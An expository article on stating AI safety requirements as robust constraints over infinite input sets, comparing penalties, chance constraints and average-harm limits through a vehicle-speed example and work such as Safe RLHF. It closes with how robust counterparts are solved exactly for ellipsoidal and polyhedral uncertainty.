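# Writing AI safety requirements as constraints over infinite input sets

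## What does it mean to require safe behaviour on every input?

Robust optimization is the branch of mathematics for finding decisions that remain acceptable in every one of a stated set of circumstances. Its early examples come from engineering, where a bridge must carry any load up to its rating and a chemical plant cannot run one stage on more material than the previous stage produced. In machine learning, the circumstances are the inputs a trained system may receive, such as sensor readings, images or a user's messages, and the safety requirement is that the system never exceed a given limit, whatever the input. Developers can also pursue safety less strictly by training the system to maximise a reward that is reduced when it behaves badly. This improves behaviour on average but does not guarantee safe behaviour on any particular input.

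### The formal statement

Let x stand for an input, and let the policy π be the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns x into an action or response π(x). The problem is then to choose π so as to

maximise E[r(x, π(x))], subject to g(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in U.

The reward r measures how useful the response is, and E averages it over the inputs that the policy receives in use. The constraint function g is also computed from the input and the response. Its value is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable and zero or negative otherwise, so a rule such as "stay at or below 10" becomes "the quantity minus 10 must not be positive". The uncertainty set U contains all the inputs on which the constraint must hold.

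Each input in U has its own inequality that the policy must satisfy, so a good response to one input cannot make up for a poor response to another, as it can in the objective. If U is continuous, for example every temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, it has infinitely many members and the problem has infinitely many constraints, as Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) point out in their survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*. The policy has only finitely many adjustable numbers, the weights of the network. A problem with finitely many decision variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program.

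The inequality holds for every x in U exactly when the largest value of g over U is zero or less. This condition replaces the infinite list with a single constraint, but that constraint contains a second optimization problem, the search for the worst input. Whether a computer can carry out that search depends on the shapes of g and U.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the standard book on the subject, rests its basic approach on three assumptions. The decision maker fixes the decision before the uncertain data become known, cannot tolerate any constraint violation while the data lie in the uncertainty set U, and takes responsibility for the consequences only while the data lie in U. A requirement on "every input" therefore covers every input in a set that somebody chose, and gives no protection outside it.

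### A speed limit for an unknown road

Suppose a controller sets the speed v of a vehicle with 10 metres of clear road ahead. The stopping distance is u·v, where u depends on the road and can take any value from 1 (dry) to 2 (wet). This formula is a simplification, since real stopping distances grow faster than speed does. The controller has no sensor for u, and its reward is v.

Here g(u, v) = u·v − 10, and each road condition gives one inequality, v ≤ 10/u. The tightest is at u = 2, so the highest speed that is safe on every road is v = 5. A designer who plans for the average road, u = 1.5, solves the "nominal problem" and gets v = 6.67. At that speed the vehicle overshoots on every road with u above 1.5, half of the range, and needs 13.3 metres on the wettest road.

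Realistic problems show the same failure, often more severely. Ben-Tal and colleagues took a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from a standard test library, and assumed that the untidy coefficients in one constraint were accurate only to 0.1 percent. The solver's optimum met that constraint with no margin, just as v = 6.67 does at u = 1.5. Under random errors of the assumed size, it violated the constraint about half the time. Under the worst combination of errors, it violated the constraint by roughly 450 percent of its right-hand side.

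### Three weaker requirements

A designer who finds the robust constraint too strict has several alternatives, which differ in what they permit on a single bad input. To compare them on the speed example, suppose every u between 1 and 2 is equally likely.

A penalty is a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to the violation, with a weight λ chosen in advance, so the objective is to maximise E[r − λ·max(0, g)]. This allows any violation on any input if the violation brings in enough reward, on that input or others. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the best speed from 7.07 to 5.13, which is still too fast for the wettest road. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore regard penalties as a tool for "soft" constraints, which a decision maker can tolerate breaking.

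An expected-cost constraint requires E[c(x, π(x))] ≤ d, where c is a harm score and d is a limit on its average. This is the usual form in safe reinforcement learning, whose standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, has an agent act over many steps while its expected total cost stays under a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies this form to language models, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, in place of hand-tuned penalties. The constraint can hold even when the result on a single input is arbitrarily bad, provided that the results on the others are good enough. If g serves as the harm score and d is zero, the constraint yields v = 6.67, because spare metres on dry roads offset missing metres on wet ones. A harm score that never goes below zero rules out this offsetting, and with d = 0 it would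 force the harm to zero on all inputs outside a set of probability zero. With any limit above zero, a model can again meet the average while violating the requirement on some inputs. In language models these violations are likely to be concentrated on certain kinds of input. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, warn that they can be serious on inputs that are rare in the training data or hard to learn, even when the model meets its average.

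A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation, g(x, π(x)) > 0, to be at most ε. The idea goes back to Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in 1958. With ε at 10 percent, the speed is 5.26 and the overshoot on the wettest road is only half a metre, but the overshoot is that small only because of the road conditions in this example. Hounie and colleagues object that such a constraint treats all violations alike, so the permitted ones may be arbitrarily large. If the wettest tenth of the roads were sheet ice with u = 20, a speed of 5.26 would still satisfy the chance constraint, but the vehicle would need 105 metres to stop on the ice.

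| Form | What it limits | Speed chosen | Stopping distance at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust constraint | every violation in U | 5 | 10 m |
| Chance constraint, ε = 10% | frequency of violations | 5.26 | 10.5 m |
| Expected-cost constraint, d = 0 | average of u·v − 10 | 6.67 | 13.3 m |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | nothing | 7.07 | 14.1 m |

Unlike the robust constraint, all three alternatives also need a probability distribution over inputs. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a chance constraint is equivalent to the robust constraint if it has to hold under every distribution on U. This is because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst input, where the probability of a violation is either zero or one.

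Infinitely many constraints do not by themselves guarantee good behaviour on every input. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) introduced a version of reinforcement learning with a continuum of constraints in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an aircraft sprays a field and must leave enough pesticide at every point. The field has infinitely many points, but the constraint at each one applies to an expected total, so if wind or the starting position varies between flights, a policy could satisfy every constraint and still leave a strip untreated on a particular day.

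### From Wald to robust optimization

The statistician Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into decision theory. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* traces his minimax decision rules to a 1939 paper. When stated for payoffs, the rule becomes maximin, which selects the alternative whose worst possible outcome is best. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, shows how to include constraints by assigning a payoff of minus infinity to any combination of decision and circumstance that breaks one. The rule then rejects every decision that breaks a constraint in any circumstance, provided that at least one decision never does.

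The constraint form dates from Soyster (1973), whose note *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* replaced the usual list of inequalities with a requirement that the whole set of possible results lie inside the set of permitted ones. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, describes the idea as "completely ignored for over two decades" and then reborn around 1997. One drawback of Soyster's model was its strictness, since it guards against every coefficient taking its worst value at once.

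The revival came from several groups at nearly the same time. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, fitted linear models to minimise the largest error that data within known bounds could produce. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, set out the general theory. Its central object, which they named the robust counterpart, is the problem that results when each uncertain constraint has to hold over its whole uncertainty set. They contrasted it with existing methods, most of which let a solution violate the uncertain constraints, either with some probability or for a penalty. They also insisted that a computer be able to solve the robust counterpart, which new algorithms for convex problems had just made realistic.

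### Unknown parameters and varied inputs

These founding papers deal mostly with ignorance. A load, a price or a material property has one true value that the designer does not know, and U is the set of values it could have. A trained policy, by contrast, receives x before it responds, and it will receive a great many different values of x while it is in use, even if nothing is unknown.

This makes no difference to the mathematics. Sniedovich illustrates the point with the problem of finding the smallest circle that encloses a given set of points, which the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester posed in 1857. Every point is known, yet the problem is written as "minimise the radius r, subject to the distance from the centre to s being at most r, for every s in the set". A robust linear program has the same structure, except that s is interpreted as one of several possible truths rather than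 one of several points that all need covering.

One of the two remaining practical differences is what the policy can respond to. If the vehicle had a sensor for u, it could drive at 10/u, which is 5 on the wettest road and 10 on the driest. It would never overshoot, and its average speed would be 6.93, higher than the unsafe 6.67. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) distinguishes "here and now" decisions, which are made before the data are known, from "wait and see" decisions, which may depend on the data. A policy is a wait-and-see rule. Real systems usually have some quantities that the policy observes and others that it does not. U then consists of pairs, and the policy responds only to the observed half of each pair.

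The other difference is whether violations actually happen. If U contains candidate values for one unknown parameter, a failure at any value other than the true one never happens, but if U contains inputs, failures do happen and their number grows with use. A system that fails on one request in a million will fail about a thousand times in a billion requests, and more often if some users search for the requests on which it fails. Deliberate search of this kind brought the semi-infinite form into deep learning. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) used this form for neural networks whose inputs an adversary may slightly alter. *Semi-infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites both that problem and safety-constrained learning as motives for new algorithms.

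### Three requirements for AI systems

The formal statement leaves more work undone for some requirements than for others. A first example is a network that turns altitude, airspeed and a few other readings into a command for an aircraft's control surfaces. The command must never exceed 15 degrees, so the constraint function is the size of the command minus 15. U is the set of all combinations of readings within the aircraft's operating range, a box in a space of a few dimensions. Instruments measure every quantity involved, and nobody will dispute whether a given command breaks the rule.

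A ban on one kind of tool call is harder. Suppose a language model that works as a coding agent must never call the tool that deletes a customer's database. A program can recognise such a call, so g is still easy to compute. Because the model samples its words from a probability distribution, g would be the probability of the forbidden call minus some tiny tolerance. The difficulty is that U now contains every text the model might read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible messages of 1,000 fragments each. That number is finite but far too large to check the messages one by one, and the messages do not form a simple shape like a box. Hounie and colleagues impose a related constraint in their experiments. On each query, the model must choose among calling a tool, answering directly, asking a follow-up question and reporting that the necessary tool is missing.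 For every query, they require the score of the correct behaviour to stay above a floor and the scores of the three wrong ones to stay below a ceiling.

For "do not help with serious harm", it is unclear how to define g. No instrument measures help or harm, and the same answer may be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. Hounie and colleagues use the probability of a refusal as a substitute. They require it to exceed a threshold on every prompt in a collection labelled unsafe, and to stay below another threshold on every safe prompt so that the model does not simply refuse everything. Subject to both conditions, they keep the model as close as possible, on average, to a helpful reference model.

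This has the same form as the problem at the start of the section, except that the constraints hold only "almost everywhere" under a distribution of prompts. They therefore do not cover prompts to which that distribution gives no probability, which may include a dangerous request disguised in a newly invented way. The substitute also relies on labels that people or other models have to supply. Whether any choice of g and U can capture the original rule depends more on the rule than on optimization.

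## How does a constraint differ from a penalty in the reward?

A constraint limits how much bad behaviour a developer will accept, while a penalty sets how much reward is subtracted for it. The two can still lead to the same policy, depending on how the penalty measures violations. Penalising the average violation over all inputs gives very different results from penalising the worst violation on any input, as the speed example shows.

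### Four penalties on the same overshoot

In the speed example, the reward is the speed v, and the vehicle overshoots by u·v − 10 metres. The highest speed that is safe for every road condition u between 1 and 2 is v = 5. All values of u are again equally likely. The designer fixes the penalty's weight, w, before training. From here on, λ means a weight that an algorithm adjusts during training.

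Suppose the designer penalises the average overshoot. At speeds between 5 and 10 the vehicle overshoots on every road with u above 10/v, and the average over all roads is

E[max(0, u·v − 10)] = 2v − 20 + 50/v = 2(v − 5)²/v.

The designer maximises v minus w times this quantity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = √(50 / (2 − 1/w)), for w above 2/3.

At smaller weights the reward for speed outgrows the penalty, and no finite speed is best. The formula gives the earlier speeds of 7.07 and 5.13. A weight of 100 gives 5.01, but no weight gives exactly 5. If the speed exceeds 5 by a small amount δ, the reward rises by δ, but the average overshoot rises by only about 0.4δ², because the vehicle overshoots only on the wettest roads and only by a little. A small enough excess therefore adds more to the reward than to the penalty, whatever the weight.

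The result changes if the designer penalises the worst overshoot, which occurs on the wettest road and equals 2v − 10. Each unit of speed above 5 then adds 1 to the reward and 2w to the penalty. For any weight w above 1/2, the best speed is therefore exactly 5.

The designer could also take the average first and penalise only the amount by which the average stopping distance exceeds 10 metres. Any weight above 2/3 then gives a speed of 6.67, the same as the expected-cost constraint. A cruder version lets the penalty go negative, so an average below 10 metres adds to the reward. Standing still is then best for any weight above 2/3, while for any weight below 2/3 going faster always increases the total reward.

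| What w multiplies | Best speed at w = 1 | Best speed at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot, E[max(0, u·v − 10)] | 7.07 | 5.13 |
| Worst overshoot, max(0, 2v − 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Excess of the average distance, max(0, 1.5v − 10) | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Average of u·v − 10, with a bonus for spare metres | 0 | 0 |

### When a penalty is exact

A penalty is "exact" if some finite weight makes it give the same solution as the constraint. To test for this, write the constraint as G(v) ≤ 0 and let p(t) be the best reward available when G may rise as far as t. The best penalised score is then the largest value of p(t) − w·t over all t ≥ 0. The penalty gives the constrained solution if

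p(t) − p(0) < w·t for every t > 0,

that is, if loosening the constraint by t never earns as much as it costs. In convex problems, where the reward is concave and the constraint function is convex, a large enough weight exists whenever some decision satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best reward rises as the constraint loosens. With several constraints, each one needs a weight above its own multiplier.

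Allowing one more metre on the wettest road raises the best speed by half a unit, which is why the threshold weight for the worst overshoot is 1/2. Allowing an average overshoot of one centimetre raises the best speed by 0.16, or 16 units per metre. Allowing a tenth of a millimetre raises it by 0.016, or about 160 units per metre. This rate grows without limit as the allowance shrinks, so no penalty weight on the average overshoot is large enough to eliminate overshoot.

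The infinite number of roads causes this failure. Suppose there were only n equally likely road conditions, the wettest being u = 2. Just above v = 5, the vehicle would overshoot only on that road, so the average overshoot would be 1/n of the overshoot there, and the penalty would be exact once w exceeded n/2. With 1,000 conditions the weight must exceed 500, and with a continuous range no weight is enough. In general, the weight needed to prevent a violation on an input is inversely proportional to that input's probability. If a language model receives a particular dangerous prompt once in a billion requests, a penalty on average harm needs a weight of roughly a billion to rule out a bad answer to it, assuming the reward and the harm score have similar scales.

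A penalty on the worst violation avoids this problem, but computing it requires the same search for the worst input as the robust constraint.

### Choosing the outcome instead of the price

In reinforcement learning, the argument for constraints grew up around averages. In the constrained Markov decision process introduced earlier, an agent at each step t observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and incurs one or more costs c₁, …, c_k, after which the environment moves at random to a new state. The expected total cost of a policy π is

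J_i(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_i(s_t, a_t)],

where γ, a number just below 1, discounts later steps. The agent must maximise its expected total reward subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i, with limits d_i that a person chooses.

In November 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this model as the standard way to state safety requirements for agents that learn by trial and error. They pointed out that engineers already describe safety as staying away from hazards, which is a constraint. They also made two objections to a fixed penalty. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a weight that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent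 safe while it is learning.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the accompanying test environments, illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

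An acceptable collision rate is a limit on an average, so a car that meets it may still crash every time on some roads. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants from earlier research, including limits on the probability of a high total cost, limits on the expected cost in the worst few percent of outcomes, and a separate limit for every state. The last is the closest to a robust constraint, although it still averages over the agent's random choice of action. They also address the criticism that constraints only move the difficulty, since somebody still has to write the cost functions and may write them badly. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already learn rewards, and that a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from one task to the next.

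Exact penalties, which apply only to violations, weaken the objection about choosing a weight, because any weight above the threshold gives the desired level. A result in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) implies that this holds for constrained Markov decision processes. The paper shows that the constrained problem is equivalent to minimising the worst case over a bounded set of multipliers, as long as the set contains an optimal multiplier and some policy meets every limit with some margin. If the set is the interval from 0 to w, the worst case is w·max(0, J − d), which is a penalty with a fixed weight. The designer still does not know the threshold in advance, but overestimating it is harmless in theory.

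### An adjustable weight on harm

Developers commonly adapt language models to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score then has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and connects them with a constraint.

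Their annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant free of risk in all 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69 percent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 percent of the safety judgements, compared with 62 percent when they had to give one overall ranking.

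The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimising −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores affect this loss, so a score of zero has no meaning. The cost model C, which scores harm, needs a meaningful zero because the constraint compares its scores with a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore added the term −log σ(s·C) to its ranking loss, with s = +1 for answers marked harmful and s = −1 for the others. This term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

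They began with a robust constraint, in which C must be at most zero for every prompt and every answer the model may give. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average, E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d sets a margin. Writing J_R for the expected reward and J_C for E[C] + d, they trained the model to maximise J_R − λ·J_C while updating the multiplier λ by

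ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C.

The multiplier λ grows while the average harm score is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. With the step size α = 0.04 used in later rounds, one update raises λ by about 4 percent when λ = 1 and the average is one point above the limit. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, and a moving average of recent harm scores approximates the true expectation.

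Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023 that answered harmful prompts freely. They trained it in three rounds, and from the second round on they added prompts that researchers had written to draw harmful answers from the current version. They limited the average harm score to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the other two. On a test set weighted towards dangerous prompts, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons with the original model.

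They also compared the first round with training on R − ν·C at seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness over safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred those of the model with the adjustable multiplier. The comparison covers only one kind of penalty, in which the weight multiplies C itself with no cut-off at zero. The model therefore earned a bonus for making harmless answers even more harmless, much as the vehicle in the speed example gained by standing still.

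The limit of −3 would also allow a good deal of harm. If nine answers score −4.2 and one harmful answer scores +7, the average is −3.08, which meets the limit. Such a constraint permits failures like the 2.45 percent of answers, about one in 41, that were still harmful.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for constraints in deep learning. They criticize only "fixed weighted-sum penalization", in which a developer adds the constraint function to the training loss with a fixed coefficient and no cut-off. Their criticism does not cover penalties that apply only to violations.

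Their mathematical argument is that in non-convex problems, which include almost all neural network training, there may be no coefficient that gives the constrained solution. One of their examples minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If ε is 0.6, the solution is x ≈ 0.64, but every weighted sum of cos x and sin x has its minimum either at x = 0, where cos x is 1 instead of 0.8, or at x = π/2, which breaks the constraint. Penalising only violations works here, because cos x + w·max(0, sin x − 0.6) has its minimum at x ≈ 0.64 for every w above 2. Training could still miss that minimum, because x = π/2 is a local minimum for every w, and gradient descent that starts nearby will end there.

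A second argument is that finding a coefficient can be slow, because each attempt takes a full training run. In one experiment, a network had to set half of its parameters to zero. A systematic search for the right coefficient took seven runs, while a method with an adjustable multiplier can need only one. In a second experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 percent to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84 percent with the multiplier and 74 percent with the coefficient that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient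 that works. The multiplier added about 5 percent to the running time in this experiment and less than 2 percent in the first.

Their last argument is about accountability. A stated limit is a claim about the model that outsiders can check, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. For example, a model that must never give an unsafe answer may end up giving a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. This argument does not depend on any particular algorithm and would still hold if penalties improved. However, Ramirez and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues' work as a large-scale example of a safety threshold for language models, and a threshold on average harm also permits a few unsafe answers. Such a threshold makes the average level more explicit, but it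 does not specify which prompts receive the bad answers.

### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues give several arguments for penalties. Some quantities are preferences with no natural limit, so a hard boundary would be arbitrary. A penalty with a fixed coefficient also requires no changes to the usual training software and often gives acceptable results. They accept these arguments for preferences but reject them for requirements that nobody may trade away.

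The more serious objection is that multipliers can be unstable. The multiplier and the model are updated in response to each other, so the pair can oscillate or diverge. The basic method fails to converge even on the cosine example, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates, which adds another setting to tune. They see this as a reason to improve constrained methods, since a penalised problem is equally non-convex and only moves the difficulty to choosing the coefficient.

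Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) deals with small add-on networks that adapt an image-and-text model to a new task. It aims to keep the adapted model's output scores for each image within the range the original model gave for that image. The paper rejects multipliers because of instability and failure to converge, and instead uses a fixed penalty on every score outside the range.

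The most direct test on language models comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They keep the reward model of Dai and colleagues but change the other two parts. A classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe replaces the cost model, and gives each answer a harm score c between 0 and 1. A penalty with a fixed weight replaces the multiplier, so that training maximises

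J_R(π) − w·max(0, E[c] − d).

This is the penalty on the excess of an average, which gave 6.67 in the speed example. Their theorem compares a policy π̂ that maximises this expression with a policy π* that solves the constrained problem, where all rewards lie between −R and R. The policy π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and if w ≥ R/ε, its expected harm exceeds the limit by at most ε.

A short derivation confirms the theorem apart from the constant. Since π* satisfies the constraint, it pays no penalty, and since π̂ is the best policy under the penalised objective,

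J_R(π̂) − w·excess ≥ J_R(π*).

The excess is never negative, so π̂ earns at least as much as π*. Rearranging gives excess ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*))/w. Two rewards between −R and R differ by at most 2R, so guaranteeing an excess of at most ε requires w ≥ 2R/ε. The published proof has R/ε instead because it uses a reward of at least zero for π*, which the theorem does not assume. With w = R/ε, the bound can fail when a safe policy earns −R and an unsafe one earns R but exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. The unsafe policy then scores R − 1.5R = −0.5R, which is higher than the safe policy's −R, even though its excess is above ε.

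The corrected theorem doesn't require convexity, but it is weaker than an exact penalty because it always allows some excess over the limit. With the weight of 20 that Pandit and colleagues used in training, the allowed excess is R/10. For a harm score between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if rewards stay well inside the range from −10 to 10. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a network of this size.

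Human judges compared the resulting model with Dai and colleagues' model on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model's answers for harmlessness 677 times and the older model's 455 times, with 40 ties. This is a win rate of 59 percent, counting each tie as half a win. The win rate for helpfulness was 54 percent.

Because both the harm score and the objective had changed, Pandit and colleagues also trained models with each change alone. They tested all four combinations on prompts of their own and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. The percentages are the share of answers that human evaluators judged safe.

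| Harm score | Training objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost model | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Original cost model | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

With either harm score, the fixed penalty did better than the multiplier without making the model useless. On JailbreakBench, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 47.0 percent with neither change to 85.5 percent with both. This is good evidence that safer training does not require a multiplier, but weaker evidence that penalties are better in principle, because a fixed weight of 20 may penalize harm more heavily than a multiplier that shrinks whenever average harm falls below the limit.

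In theory, raising the weight of an exact penalty beyond the threshold changes nothing. But in another of their experiments, at a weight of 30, all the answers were safe and many became much less helpful. One likely reason is that training applies the penalty to the average of each small batch of answers. A batch's average can exceed the limit by chance even when the true average does not, and a larger weight increases the penalty on such batches.

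### Average harm or harm on every input

Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces "safety in expectation (not per-sample)", despite the word "certifiable" in the title. They decided against constraining each response because that would require what they call "brittle max-violation optimization".

The method does treat answers individually after training. Given a prompt, the model can draw several answers and return the one with the highest value of r − w·max(0, c − d), where r and c are the scores of that single answer. If at least one of the answers is within the limit, the argument behind the theorem also bounds the harm score of the chosen answer, again with 2R in place of R. In a test with ten draws on each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when the same selection used the older model.

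A developer therefore has two separate choices. The first is whether to state a limit and let an algorithm find the weight or to fix the weight in advance. The second is whether to apply the requirement to an average or to each input. All four combinations exist. The entry for Hounie and colleagues refers to their limits on refusals, described earlier.

| | On the average | On each input |
|---|---|---|
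| Constraint | Dai and colleagues | Hounie and colleagues |
| Fixed penalty | Pandit and colleagues, in training | *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* |

Most work on "constrained" alignment of language models replaces the fixed weight with a stated limit but keeps the average. One example is *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which adjusts a model's output without retraining it. The paper lists several successors to the work of Dai and colleagues. SafeDPO reaches the constrained solution through supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. HC-RLHF replaces the plain average with a safety guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, but that distribution shows only how often each score occurs, not which prompts produce it.

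Going from a limit on average harm to a limit on every input is harder than going from a penalty to a constraint. Developers can estimate average harm from a sample of ordinary prompts, but a limit on every prompt requires them to find the prompts on which the model does worst. If the harm score is learned, that search will also find prompts on which the score is wrong.

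## Can a problem with infinitely many constraints be solved?

Standard software can solve many problems with infinitely many constraints exactly, sometimes with little more work than the nominal problem takes. Let θ stand for the finitely many numbers that the designer chooses, such as the weights of a policy, and let

G(θ) = the largest value of g(x, θ) over all x in U.

The robust constraint is then G(θ) ≤ 0. If g is a convex function of θ for each fixed x, then G is convex too, because the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. A convex problem therefore stays convex with infinitely many constraints, but a computer may be unable to evaluate G. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the robust counterpart of a convex problem is in general intractable. They mean that it is "NP-hard", so an algorithm that solved it in time growing only polynomially with the size of the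 problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The exact methods work for combinations of g and U whose maximum has a formula or can be replaced by something simpler.

### Ellipsoids

Take a linear constraint a₁θ₁ + … + a_nθ_n ≤ b, or aᵀθ ≤ b for short, with uncertain coefficients a. Suppose that a lies in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with centre ā:

a = ā + Pz, where ‖z‖₂ ≤ 1.

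Here ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector z, and the matrix P sets how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. The largest possible value of the left-hand side is

max aᵀθ = āᵀθ + max (Pz)ᵀθ
= āᵀθ + max zᵀ(Pᵀθ)
= āᵀθ + ‖Pᵀθ‖₂.

The last step holds because the product zᵀc is never larger than the length of z times the length of c, and equals it when z points the same way as c. The infinite family of constraints is therefore equivalent to the single constraint

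āᵀθ + ‖Pᵀθ‖₂ ≤ b.

This is the nominal constraint plus a safety margin that depends on the decision. A problem with a linear objective and constraints of this form is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this result in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* to show that linear programs with ellipsoidal uncertainty are tractable.

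For example, suppose two motors share a circuit that can supply 10 amps, and both run at the same load t. Each nominally draws 1 amp per unit of load, so the nominal limit on the load is t = 5. The true draws per unit of load are 1 + 0.3z₁ and 1 + 0.4z₂ amps, where z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. The margin is √(0.09t² + 0.16t²) = 0.5t, so the constraint becomes 2.5t ≤ 10 and the highest safe load is t = 4. The worst case is z = (0.6, 0.8), in which both motors draw more than expected but neither reaches its maximum.

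### Polyhedra

A polyhedron is a set that finitely many linear inequalities describe, such as a box. Write it as all z with Dz + q ≥ 0, and again let a = ā + Pz. Gorissen and colleagues derive the counterpart in three steps. The first replaces the infinite family with its worst case:

āᵀθ + max {(Pᵀθ)ᵀz : Dz + q ≥ 0} ≤ b.

The second replaces the maximum with a minimum. Take any vector p ≥ 0 with Dᵀp = −Pᵀθ. For every z in the polyhedron,

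(Pᵀθ)ᵀz = −pᵀDz ≤ pᵀq,

because Dz ≥ −q and p has no negative entries. Every such p therefore gives an upper bound on the maximum. Linear-programming duality adds that the smallest of these bounds equals the maximum, provided that the maximum is finite. The constraint becomes

āᵀθ + min {qᵀp : Dᵀp = −Pᵀθ, p ≥ 0} ≤ b.

The third step drops the word "min". If any one p brings the left-hand side down to b, the minimum does so too. The decision θ is therefore robust exactly when some p satisfies

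āᵀθ + qᵀp ≤ b, Dᵀp = −Pᵀθ, p ≥ 0.

These are finitely many linear conditions on θ and p together, so a linear program remains a linear program. The vector p also works as a proof, because anyone can check the conditions with a little arithmetic, and if they hold, the original constraint holds at every point of the polyhedron.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ in the motor example can each take any value from −1 to 1 independently. The polyhedron is now a square, so p has four entries, one for each side. Setting the two entries for the upper limits to 0.3t and 0.4t, and the other two to zero, gives a margin of 0.7t. The highest safe load falls to 10/2.7 = 3.70, because both motors may now reach their maximum at once.

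A linear function over a polyhedron is largest at a corner, so with two uncertain quantities a designer could have checked the four corners of the square. With 100, the box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners (about 10³⁰), which is too many to check, but the dual version adds only 200 variables.

*Selected topics in robust convex optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2008) extends the same argument to sets described by linear, second-order cone or semidefinite constraints, under a mild technical condition. Bertsimas and colleagues explain that for a ball in any norm, the margin is the dual norm of the decision. A box is a ball in the largest-entry norm, whose dual is the l1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, so the margin in the square was 0.3t + 0.4t.

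### A comparison of running times

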